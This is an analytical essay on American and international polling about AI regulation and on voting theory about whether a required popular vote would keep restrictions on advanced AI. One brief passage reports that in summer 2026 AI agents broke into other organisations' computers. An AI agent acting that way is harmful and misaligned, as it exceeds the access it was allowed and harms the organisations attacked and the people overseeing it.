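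Researchers can reduce the effect of people's tendency to agree with survey statements by including some that point in the opposite direction. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI by averaging answers to three statements, each on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two were in favour of slowing AI. The third was "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development", and its scale was reversed so that a 7 counted as a 1. A person who answered 7 to everything would score 5 instead of 7. With two statements on each side, that person would have scored 4, the midpoint. The paper's measure of support for banning advanced AI used three statements in favour of bans and none against, so the same person would get the maximum score.

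A bigger weakness of AIPI's statements is probably that respondents could agree without giving anything up. An off switch sounds like something any machine should have, and AIPI did not specify who would control it or what it would cost to build. The statement about AI smarter than humans is similar to the ban in the forced choices, since both would stop companies from building more capable systems until somebody had shown that they were safe, though the ban is broader because it covers every system more powerful than today's. While 82% agreed with the statement, 63% chose the ban over no regulation, and only 21% chose it over guardrails. At least 61% of respondents therefore agreed with the statement but did not choose the ban over guardrails.

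A vote on whether to lift a restriction would resemble the forced-choice questions more than the statements, because voters would choose between two outcomes and campaigners would make sure they knew the possible drawbacks of each.

### The sponsor and its panel

A sponsor can shape a poll without falsifying anything by choosing which alternatives people see and which results to publicise. AIPI, which describes itself as an independent non-profit, wrote the survey questions itself. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), in effect argues for binding standards.

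In AIPI's main pairings, the deregulatory option was no new rules for developers at all, which is easy to beat. AIPI's preferred policies had smaller leads over milder alternatives. On testing advanced models before release, 65% chose required government review and 22% chose voluntary review. On safety standards, 62% preferred government-led ones and 24% preferred company-led ones.

The institute also somewhat overstated its results. According to the report, the central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the published wording of the three pairings on regulation contains no counterargument. The report calls partisan differences negligible and puts the widest at 11 points, on export controls. Yet 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban over no regulation, a gap of 17 points. In a press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI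 Safety Guardrails are Attached*, AIPI claimed majority support for data centres with guardrails. A majority did choose them over unregulated data centres, but only 47% chose them over a ban.

None of this makes the underlying figures wrong, and anyone can check them because AIPI published the full wording and results. Its respondents came from opt-in web panels supplied by the company Cint. In 2023, AIPI paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions with identical wording, and reported that the results were close. This gives some reassurance about the panel, although YouGov also relies on volunteers. Any slant in the wording would have affected both polls, so comparing them can't reveal it.

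The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* offers a better check because it used a probability panel. In its survey, which began five days after AIPI's ended, 61% of adults opposed a data centre near their home, close to the 57% who chose to keep data centres out when AIPI's alternative was to have them without rules. On regulation, AIPI's earlier *New Polling* had found similar majorities. Voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails to no regulation by 81% to 6%, and voters in toss-up House districts did so by 81% to 8%. The result seems easy to reproduce, at least when the alternative is no regulation.

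### The pause questions of 2023

Two pollsters found different levels of American support for a pause in AI development. After the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, YouGov asked three versions of the question and found 58% to 61% in support and 19% to 23% opposed. Elsey and Moss (2023) report in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* that the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults a similar question on April 14 and found 51% in support, 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know.

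Elsey and Moss attribute the lower support to their more neutral wording. One of YouGov's versions mentioned more than 1,000 signatories. Elsey and Moss instead wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed, and briefly described what other technology leaders thought. They wanted to limit demand effects, in which respondents give the answer the pollster seems to want.

But one of YouGov's versions included a short statement of the opposing view, and 60% still supported a pause while 21% opposed it. Within YouGov's polling, adding a counterargument changed support by 2 points at most. Compared with that version, Elsey and Moss found 9 points less support, 4 points more opposition, and 5 points more people who took no side. Their wording may have made people hesitate more than it turned them against a pause. Differences between the two samples could also explain part of the gap.

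How pollsters describe AI itself may matter more. Monmouth University found in January 2023 that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while Elsey and Moss found 48%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which could bring hostile robots to mind. Elsey and Moss also offered more answers to choose from, and they could not determine which difference was responsible. The two polls used very similar wording to ask whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, yet 55% of Monmouth's respondents and 70% of Elsey and Moss's said it should. A 15-point gap between two polls is therefore weak evidence of a wording effect unless the pollsters assigned the versions at random.

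The time horizon also appeared to have a large effect. When YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without setting a time limit, 44% answered very or somewhat likely. When Elsey and Moss specified the next ten years, 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely, and 22% did for the next fifty. Elsey and Moss warned that questions on such an unfamiliar subject can elicit pseudo-opinions, which are answers people make up on the spot. Americans have had three more years of AI since then, so fewer of their answers today should be pseudo-opinions.

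### Arguments about China and cost

Voters deciding whether to loosen a restriction would hear many arguments that pollsters tend to leave out. Fear of falling behind has become a powerful political argument against AI regulation, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. Campaigners could also argue that restrictions delay medical treatments or keep prices high.

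A pollster can measure the effect of such an argument by showing it to a randomly chosen half of the sample. With 500 people in each half and opinion fairly evenly divided, a difference between the halves is unlikely to be due to chance only if it exceeds about 6 points. YouGov's three versions in 2023 come close to such a test, though a sentence in a questionnaire is a much weaker treatment than months of advertising. In June, AIPI attached arguments from both sides to several of its questions but never asked the same questions without them. Its results therefore measure support among respondents who had read an objection, but not how much the objection reduced that support.

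| Policy | Opponents' argument in the question | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Cybersecurity requirements for AI companies | Costly compliance, slower development | 70% | 14% | 17% |
| Formal review of advanced models | Red tape, slower innovation, too much control by officials | 65% | 19% | 15% |
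| Government testing for national security risks | Too much government influence, slower American development | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | Foreign influence, and China developing AI without restrictions | 55% | 26% | 19% |

The policy whose opponents mentioned China had the least support. That argument may have lowered support, or Americans may like international rules less than domestic ones. The Fox News poll in May had also found voters divided over coordinating with other countries.

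Younger voters were much less supportive of some of these policies. Among voters under 35, 46% supported mandatory safety tests and 32% opposed them, compared with 83% and 4% among those aged 65 and over. In the same younger group, 74% had agreed that powerful AI should have an off switch. The two questions covered different measures, and AIPI interviewed only 215 people under 35, but the drop suggests that agreement with a safety statement is a poor guide to how young people would vote after hearing both sides.

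AIPI's respondents also cared a great deal about national advantage. Asked to choose a goal for AI policy, 71% gave priority to keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. Both supporters of export controls and companies that want restrictions lifted to stay ahead of China can cite this result. AIPI came closest to setting safety against advantage when it asked respondents to choose between helping American companies develop AI quickly and reviewing advanced models for serious risks. Respondents read that some leaders favoured speed to stay ahead of foreign competitors, and 69% still chose review. But a review might reduce the United States' lead only slightly, whereas a ban on more powerful systems could eliminate it.

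AIPI also did not name anything voters personally stood to lose, such as a treatment for a sick relative. The opponents' arguments were about companies, officials and foreign governments, which voters may well care less about.

### Safety and innovation in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a conjoint experiment to test what people want from AI regulation. In such an experiment, people choose between policies whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate each feature's effect separately. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, using online panels run by the company Dynata.

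Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short passage about the benefits and risks of AI in that area. Each proposal's purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop the regulation, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Respondents had to choose one proposal from each pair, with no "not sure" option, then rate both from 1 to 7.

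On average, a proposal was about 12.5 percentage points more likely to win if its purpose was safety rather than innovation. Putting governments rather than firms in charge added only about 3 points, as did regulating internationally rather than nationally. The effect of safety was similar in all three areas, from just under 12 points in policing to just under 14 in warfare.

The gap of about 12.5 points between safety and innovation proposals measures something different from the majorities in most polls. Safety proposals won about 56% of their comparisons and innovation proposals about 44%, but many of those comparisons were between two proposals with the same purpose. There were eight possible proposals, four about safety and four about innovation, and the software never paired identical ones, so three of the seven possible opponents of any safety proposal were also about safety. In those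 pairs one safety proposal wins and another loses, which pulls the average towards 50%. The entire gap comes from the other four sevenths of the pairs. Dividing 12.5 by 4/7 gives about 22 points, so safety proposals won by roughly 61% to 39% when paired with innovation proposals.

| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Effect of safety over innovation, in points | Approximate share choosing safety when the purposes differed |
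|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22.2 | 69% |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21.0 | 68% |
| United States | 5.40 | 16.8 | 65% |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14.2 | 62% |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9.3 | 58% |
| India | 4.77 | 3.0 (not significant) | 53% |
| China | 5.59 | 1.3 (not significant) | 51% |

The American figure of 65% is close to the result of the Rutgers survey, in which 70% of those who chose a side preferred strict regulation to minimal regulation. It is well below the 80% in the Fox News and Gallup polls. One likely reason is that both proposals in the experiment regulated AI, so people who mainly wanted some regulation would get it either way. Innovation proposals also had average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that many people who preferred safety found the alternative acceptable.

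Carelessness probably reduced the gap as well, because people who choose at random push every result towards an even split. Lundgren and Tallberg included a question that told people to ignore it and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok", and 39% of respondents failed this check (44% among Americans). Preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

A split of 61 to 39 also doesn't show how firmly people hold the preference. It would occur if 61% of people always chose safety and 39% always chose innovation, but also if 22% always chose safety and everybody else chose between the two at random. A campaign to loosen restrictions would have far more persuadable voters in the second case.

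Chinese respondents were the most supportive of regulation in general, but they split almost evenly when choosing between safety and innovation. If they had no preference, a gap as large as theirs would occur by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.072), above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. They also rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to habits in answering surveys rather than to real differences of opinion. The same habits may have raised their agreement that AI requires regulation.

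Lundgren and Tallberg write that citizens in all seven countries prefer safety, but the evidence is firm for only five, because the results for China and India fall just short of significance. Both results become significant without the survey weights. But India's weights correct for a shortage of people with little schooling, so heavily that one respondent could count 17 times, and dropping the weights would give educated people too much influence. Surveys of Americans and Europeans are therefore a poor guide to how cautious Chinese or Indian voters would be.

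People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly, while being on the political left or right made little difference. Respondents who answered three factual questions about AI correctly preferred safety about as much as the others. This casts some doubt on the Future of Life Institute's finding that knowledgeable people are more cautious, although the better-informed group supported regulation more strongly in general.

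Social position mattered more. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of these. The effect of safety was 8.5 points smaller in the privileged group, although that group preferred governments to technology firms more strongly. They had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, and affluent professionals are only a rough stand-in for the people who write AI laws. But if legislators and officials share the privileged group's priorities, a popular-mandate requirement would give the final decision to people who care more about safety and less about innovation than those who would otherwise make it.

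## How stable the attitudes have been

The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly moved since. But a steady national figure can hide many individual changes of mind, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. People may also change a long-held opinion after using the technology or watching others use it. If national opinion is steady, a government that loses a vote on loosening a restriction can expect to lose the next one. It may not have to wait long to win, though, if many individual voters are unsettled in their views, or if a few years of experience with AI tend to change their minds.

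### The national totals

Measuring a trend requires asking the same question of the same kind of sample at least twice, and few questions about AI have been repeated this way over more than a year or two. Pew, however, has asked every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the full series.

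| Year | More excited, all adults | More concerned, all adults | Concerned, 18–29 | Concerned, 30–49 | Concerned, 50–64 | Concerned, 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

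Nearly all of the rise came in the year ChatGPT made AI widely discussed. Since 2023 the total has stayed between 50% and 52%, partly because opposite changes among age groups happened to offset each other. Over those three years, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. These changes are too large to be sampling error alone, even though each age group is only a fraction of the 3,488 people Pew interviewed in June 2026. Concern was 19 points higher among the oldest Americans than among the youngest in 2023, and the gap is now 4 points.

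Worry about jobs is probably part of the reason. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the share among all adults rose from 64% to 71%. Job loss is one of the easier fears about AI for a government to bargain over.

Pew's question is about feelings rather than laws, and the polls that track views on regulation cover shorter periods. Navigator Research found that the share wanting more regulation rose 6 points between December 2025 and October 2026. In Annenberg's polling, the share saying the government had done too little rose from 65% in spring 2026 to 68% in summer, which is within the margin of error. Neither series shows a decline in support for regulation.

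Confidence in the government as a regulator has also looked steady in total, while the two parties have swapped places. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares 2024 with February 2026:

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
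| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026, so presumably many respondents were judging the president. Before any vote on loosening a restriction, an administration would have to propose the change and vouch for its safety. On these figures, about three quarters of the other party's supporters would start out doubting that administration's competence. The proposal could still pass, but its sponsors would need either an unusually popular president or endorsements from people the other side trusts.

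### Comparisons that look like trends

AIPI twice asked people to choose between a ban on more advanced AI and no regulation. The ban led by 48% to 18% in January 2025, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, and by 63% to 17% in June 2026. Sampling error could account for about 6 points at most of the 15-point rise in support for a ban, but the two polls also differ in other ways, so the rest may not reflect a change in opinion.

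| | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,228 Americans | 1,007 likely voters |
| Systems covered by the ban | "Larger" than those in existence | "More powerful" than those in existence |
| Ban | 48% | 63% |
| No regulation | 18% | 17% |
| Not sure | 34% | 19% |
| Democrats choosing the ban | 47% | 73% |
| Republicans choosing the ban | 48% | 56% |

The wording in AIPI (2025) may have confused some people, since it isn't obvious what makes an AI system large. Likely voters also tend to follow politics more closely than other adults, so they are more likely to have a view. Both differences would produce more "not sure" answers in January 2025, and almost all of the change is in that row. Among people who picked a side, support for the ban rose only from 73% to 79%. In June, AIPI also asked respondents sixteen questions about AI before this one, and many of those described serious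 dangers.

AIPI has also asked several times whether people are more excited or more concerned about AI. The concerned share fell from 62% in July 2023 to 50% in January 2025, then rose to 56% in June 2026. Pew's total moved by no more than 2 points over roughly the same period, so the dip in AIPI's figures more likely reflects differences between its samples than a change in public opinion. The January 2025 sample may have included unusually few people who were concerned about AI. This is another reason to doubt the size of the rise in support for a ban. Some of the rise is probably real, particularly among Democrats, whose attitudes moved the same way in Pew's data, but nobody can tell from these two polls whether the real rise was 5 points or 15.

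A worse comparison, between different questions put to different groups, would show the opposite trend. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for AIPI, reported in Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants*, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. In September 2026, 64% of adults in Labow thought AI was developing too fast. These figures would suggest that demand for caution fell by 8 points.

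The 2023 poll asked what should happen, while the 2026 poll asked people to judge the present pace. The Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies attitudes to AI and its moral status, also asked Americans about the pace of development in 2023. In that survey, 49% called it too fast, 30% thought it was fine, 2.5% called it too slow, and 19% were uncertain. Answers to the two questions were therefore already 23 points apart in 2023.

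Answers to similar questions show the opposite trend. The share answering "too fast" when asked about the pace of AI rose from 49% in 2023 to 63% or 64% in 2026. In September 2026, 77% of adults told Quinnipiac University that companies should slow down (47%) or stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated (30%), compared with AIPI's 72% in 2023. Neither pair is a proper series, because different organisations wrote the questions and drew the samples.

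The Sentience Institute's own repeated survey is better evidence for the earlier years. The institute asked Americans some of the same questions in 2021 and 2023, and reported that they had become more opposed to building AI systems with minds of their own. By 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a six-month pause. This fits the jump in Pew's series and suggests that ChatGPT's arrival affected what people wanted done about AI as well as how they felt about it.

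### The incidents of summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into other organisations' computers. These disclosures were a good test of whether a few months of bad news could change public opinion. Pew's latest survey came too early to capture their effect, but Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, which Quinnipiac described as little changed.

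Even with the incidents fresh in the news, 52% of respondents who were asked to choose were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous agents doing it. Proof that a system reliably obeys its operators would reassure only the second group, because the first would presumably still worry about who the operators were.

What did change was the attention people paid. Navigator Research asks Americans to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, and the share picking AI rose through the year:

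| Month | AI among the top five issues |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| October 2026 | 21% |

The fastest growth came after the July incidents, but this was also during the last months of a midterm election campaign, and the monthly readings can't separate the two effects. AI now ranks level with crime and taxes. Americans are still about three times as likely to pick inflation and living costs (61%) as AI, and about twice as likely to pick the economy and jobs (44%) or healthcare (41%). In AIPI's June poll, 74% of likely voters already expected AI to become a more important political issue.

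Nearly four fifths of Americans do not put AI among their top five concerns. Most of them still give an opinion on it when polled, and political scientists have argued for sixty years about how meaningful such opinions are.

### Whether the same people give the same answer

The argument began with Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). It used a panel survey in which University of Michigan interviewers asked the same group of Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, on matters such as school desegregation, foreign aid and federal housing. National totals were fairly steady, but individual answers often changed. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

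Converse tested whether people had simply changed their minds. If opinions drift, people's 1956 answers should predict their 1958 answers better than their 1960 answers, since they had twice as long to drift by 1960. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the 1956 answers predicted both about equally well. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views on this question, while everybody else was answering more or less at random. He called such answers "non-attitudes".

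Christopher Achen objected, in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), that the questions might be at fault. A person with a settled view may answer a vague question differently on two occasions. Vague questions would therefore produce the same lack of drift. Later researchers supported Achen by finding that people's scores become much more stable when answers to many questions on a topic are averaged. But voters in a referendum answer one question, once, so any error they make on that occasion counts.

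John Zaller offered a third account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people hold a mixture of considerations on each issue rather than a finished opinion. On AI, these might include a news story about a chatbot that gave dangerous advice or a cousin whose scan an AI system read correctly. When asked a question, people answer from whichever considerations come to mind, which depends partly on the question's wording and the week's news. Their answers therefore vary even though they are neither guessing nor changing their minds.

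Poll results can stay steady even when many people change their answers. Suppose that 70% of what a person has heard about AI favours caution, and that three considerations, drawn at random, come to mind at each interview. If the person gives the cautious answer whenever at least two of the three favour it, the probability of that answer is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%. The chance of giving different answers in two interviews is 2 × 0.78 × 0.22, or about one third. In a country of such people, every poll would show a 78% majority for caution, but about a third of the population would change their answers between any two polls. Despite the steady majority, a ballot campaign that evened out what people had heard would reduce the cautious share to 50%.

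Some answers about AI do seem to come from mixed considerations. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the statement was reversed, so some people seem to have taken both sides within a few minutes.

Annenberg's panel is the closest thing to Converse's study for AI. Annenberg interviewed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and 1,241 of them again between June 16 and July 19. For three of the opinions and habits it measured, it reports the correlation between people's first and second answers, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country, 0.55 for views on building data centres nearby, and 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month.

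Converse's 13 in 20 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. Opinions about AI therefore look steadier than typical opinions of the 1950s did, although Annenberg asked again after four months and Michigan after two years. People's reports of their own AI use were scarcely more consistent than their opinions. Habits do change in four months, but some of that inconsistency must come from careless or approximate answers, as Achen would expect. The same carelessness presumably affects the opinion questions.

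Annenberg does not report how many people switched, but its margins of error allow a rough estimate. Give each person a score of +1 for moving to the answer that the government has done too little, −1 for moving away from it, and 0 for staying put. The average score was 0.034, or 3.4 points, with a margin of 3.7 points either way. If s is the share of people who switched in either direction, that margin should be about 1.96 × √(1.67 × (s − 0.034²)/1,241), where 1.67 is the survey's design effect. Solving for s gives about 27%. The same method can be applied to opposition to local data centres, with these results:

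| Answer | Moved to it | Moved away from it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | About 15% | About 12% | +3.4 points |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | About 19% | About 7% | +12.5 points |

These estimates assume that weighting affects changes in people's answers as much as it affects the answers themselves. If they are about right, 54% of adults said in both interviews that the government had done too little, 27% said so in one, and 19% said so in neither. The published majority of about two thirds would then consist of the 54% who held the view consistently and those of the 27% who happened to express it that day. To win a simple majority, a proposal to loosen a restriction would need the 19%, most of the people who wavered, and a few of those who had been consistent. Under a two-thirds rule, it would need many more of the consistent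 group.

The two rows show different kinds of movement. Nearly as many people moved away from supporting regulation as moved towards it, which is what Converse and Zaller would both predict for a public that isn't really changing. Almost three people turned against data centres for every one who came round to them, and opposition rose from 49% to 61% of adults in four months. Opinion on AI can evidently change fast when the proposal is concrete and the site is nearby.

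Annenberg interviewed the same people only twice, so it can't run Converse's test for drift. A third round would show whether those who changed their answers are switching back and forth or gradually changing their views.

### Whether using AI softens opinion

Growing familiarity with AI does not seem to have made Americans more accepting of it over the past two years. The share who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), while Pew's measure of concern went from 51% to 52%. The rise in use is a little uncertain because Pew Research Center changed its question in 2026. Previously, it had asked only people who had heard of chatbots, and had asked whether they had ever used one. In Annenberg's panel, where the wording stayed the same, reported use fell between spring and summer. The share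 who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%.

People who use AI a lot like it better. In Navigator's October survey, 40% of frequent users were more hopeful than anxious and 26% were more anxious than hopeful. Among people who used it rarely or never, 11% were more hopeful and 58% more anxious. But enthusiasts take up a technology first, so the difference may have existed before any of them started using AI. Annenberg could test this by tracking the people who started using AI between its two interviews.

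Concern has risen most since 2023 among the youngest adults, even though adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT. This counts against the idea that using AI reassures people. Young adults' experience may have taught them what AI can do to a job application or an essay assignment. Concern has fallen among people aged 50 to 64, which fits better with the expectation that opinion will soften, though nobody has shown that using AI caused the decline.

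Using or liking AI also does little to reduce the demand for rules. In Navigator's polling, 62% of frequent AI users wanted more regulation, as did 57% of those who said they love the technology. Annenberg found that 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. The figure for heavy users rose 3 points between spring and summer. People can find a chatbot useful every day and still want more capable systems restricted, so growing use of current products is a poor predictor of how people would vote on future ones.

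### Driverless cars and test-tube babies

Opinion has softened towards other machines and procedures that many people once feared. In San Francisco, where driverless taxis became a common sight in 2023, the local political group GrowSF found that voters' support for them rose from about 44% in September 2023 to about 67% in July 2025. Most Americans had no such taxis nearby, and in a national survey in early 2025 by AAA, the motorists' organisation, 61% of drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car and 13% said they would trust one.

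The contrast exaggerates the effect of familiarity, since voters can support a taxi service that they would be nervous to ride in. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, California suspended the company's permit, and Cruise never resumed driverless service in San Francisco. Its rival Waymo, which had a better record, stayed. Enforcement may also have contributed to the rise in support by removing the worse operator.

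Americans accepted in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, more quickly. In a 1969 Harris poll, when the procedure was still hypothetical, a majority reportedly thought it was against God's will. The first baby conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. Within weeks, Gallup polled Americans after presenting an argument on each side, and found 60% in favour and 28% opposed. By 2024, Gallup found that 82% considered the procedure morally acceptable. The three questions differ too much to form a series, but wording alone is unlikely to explain the change from majority opposition to majority support.

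Very few of the people Gallup polled in 1978 had any personal experience of in vitro fertilization, but they had seen pictures of a healthy baby and could easily imagine a couple who wanted one. They also learned from a birth in another country, which their own government could not have prevented. A national restriction on advanced AI would still allow this kind of learning if a foreign system turned out safe and useful. The international agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would deliberately prevent it, because they think the first demonstration might itself be a disaster.

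Public acceptance alone did not change the American rules on fertilisation research either. From 1975, federal regulations required an ethics advisory board to review each proposal before the government could fund it. The board reported in 1979 that such research could be acceptable, and most of the public apparently agreed. The government did not act on the report, and in 1980 it let the board lapse. Without a board to review proposals, the government could not fund any until Congress removed the requirement in 1993.

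## Why a required vote tends to keep the existing rule, and when it does not

An electorate cannot lapse the way the ethics board for fertilisation research did. But it can keep rejecting a change that would leave most of its members better off. It can also end up approving a much looser rule than it wanted.

### Voters who cannot tell whether they will gain

Rational voters may reject a reform even when they all know that most of them would gain from it. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, traced this to uncertainty about who the winners would be. Rodrik later gave a simple example in *Understanding Economic Policy Reform*. A reform would raise the incomes of 51 of 100 voters by 5 zlotys each and lower those of the other 49 by 1 zloty each, for a net gain of 206 zlotys. If everyone knew which group they were in, the reform would pass by 51 to 49. Suppose instead that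 49 people know they will gain, while the remaining 51 know only that two of them will gain and 49 will lose. Each of the 51 then expects (2 × 5 − 49 × 1)/51, or about −0.76 zlotys, so all 51 vote no and the reform fails.

The original paper has an example with wider margins, in which a reform would give 60% of people a gain of 0.2 each and the other 40% a loss of 0.2 each. Before the vote, 40% of people know they will gain. The remaining 60% don't know how the reform will affect them individually, and only a third of them will gain, so each expects to lose about 0.067 and votes against it. The reform loses by 60 to 40, even though 60% would like it once it was in force.

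Uncertainty can also help pass a reform that leaves most people worse off. In another of the paper's examples, 30% of people would gain 0.3 each and 70% would lose 0.067 each, but only 10% know in advance that they will gain. The other 90% expect an average gain of 0.015, so everybody votes yes and most regret it. If the country votes only once, Fernandez and Rodrik see no reason to expect one kind of mistake more than the other.

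The bias towards the existing rule appears when people can vote again. After a bad reform passes, the disappointed 70% learn that they lost and can repeal it. After a good reform fails, nobody learns who would have gained, so the 51 uncertain voters in Rodrik's example have the same expectations the following year and vote no again. Fernandez and Rodrik used this to explain why South Korea, Chile and Turkey opened their economies to trade under authoritarian governments and against the wishes of businesses, which later became the policy's firmest defenders.

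An accountant who can't tell whether better AI would raise her pay or take her job is like one of the 51. If her country keeps its restriction, she won't find out from experience at home, but she might learn from what happens in a country without one.

Fernandez and Rodrik assumed that voters know a reform's total effect and care only about their expected gain. Neither assumption suits superintelligence, where the main dispute is about the total effect. Suppose Rodrik's reform had a 5% chance of failing and costing every voter 100 zlotys. Even the 49 voters who know they would gain 5 zlotys if it succeeded would then expect to lose 0.25 zlotys (0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 100), and would vote no. Telling people whether they would gain from a successful reform wouldn't win this vote, but good evidence that the disaster won't happen would.

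Their argument also shows why a bargain may be hard to strike. The 51 winners could pay each of the 49 losers 2 zlotys and still keep about 3 each. But Rodrik points out that nobody should believe a promise to pay later, because once the reform is in force, the winners are a majority and can continue it without paying. A law could require a two-thirds vote to cancel the payments, and the 51 winners could not reach that threshold on their own.

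Paying in advance would also work. If the 49 certain winners gave each of the 51 uncertain voters 1 zloty before the reform took effect, each winner would pay about 1.04 zloty, and each uncertain voter would expect a net gain of 0.24 and vote yes. AI companies that wanted a restriction lifted would therefore do better to offer money now than a share of future profits, unless the law prevented a later majority from taking that share away.

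In a 2004 comment also titled *Resistance to Reform*, Antonio Ciccone disputed the claim that reforms are easily reversed. He argued that people move into the activities a reform rewards, and may then vote to keep it even if they would have rejected it had they known the results in advance. This seems likely for AI, because within a few years of a vote to loosen the rules, firms would have reorganised around the new systems and workers would have trained to use them. A second vote might come too late to reverse the first, even if the systems were still under human control.

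### What the writer of the proposal can get

Voters in a referendum usually choose between one proposal and the existing rule, which gives whoever writes the proposal a great deal of power. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed this with American school budgets in mind. Officials who want the largest possible budget make a proposal, and voters can only accept it or let spending fall back to a level fixed by law.

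The same reasoning applies to a scale of looseness from 0, a complete ban on advanced AI, to 10, no limits at all. Suppose the existing rule is at 1 and the median voter, with as many people on the stricter side as on the looser side, wants it at 3. If voters dislike a rule that is too loose as much as one that is too strict by the same amount, the median voter finds 5 as good as 1 and will accept anything in between. A company that wants the loosest rule it can get will propose 5, or slightly less, and win, although a majority would have preferred 3 if it had been on the ballot.

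If the existing rule is at 3, the median voter's preferred level, or is already looser than that, every proposal to loosen it fails. The requirement is in effect a veto only in these cases.

When the existing rule is stricter than the median voter prefers, the loosest proposal that can pass is at twice the median voter's preferred point minus the existing rule. A complete ban at 0 would let the company get 6, whereas a milder restriction at 2 would let it get only 4. If the company has sole control of the proposal, people who want AI strictly limited could thus end up with looser rules by making the original restriction too severe.

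The AI Policy Institute's polling fits this picture fairly well, since its respondents preferred a ban to no regulation but guardrails to a ban.

Romer and Rosenthal assumed a single vote, full turnout and a proposer who knows exactly what voters want. Real companies don't know where the median voter stands, so asking for 5 would risk a humiliating defeat, and a cautious company might ask for 4. A follow-up paper, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal 1979), covers uncertain turnout and sequences of elections. A single scale is also a simplification, because someone worried about jobs and someone worried about extinction could disagree about which of two rules is looser.

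They proposed to test the theory in Oregon, where school districts could spend up to a limit without asking voters. Each district's limit was based on its 1916 spending and rose by 6% a year. If the theory was right, districts that had spent little in 1916 would later spend more than comparable ones, because their officials could threaten voters with a smaller budget if they rejected the proposed one.

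### Other bodies that must agree

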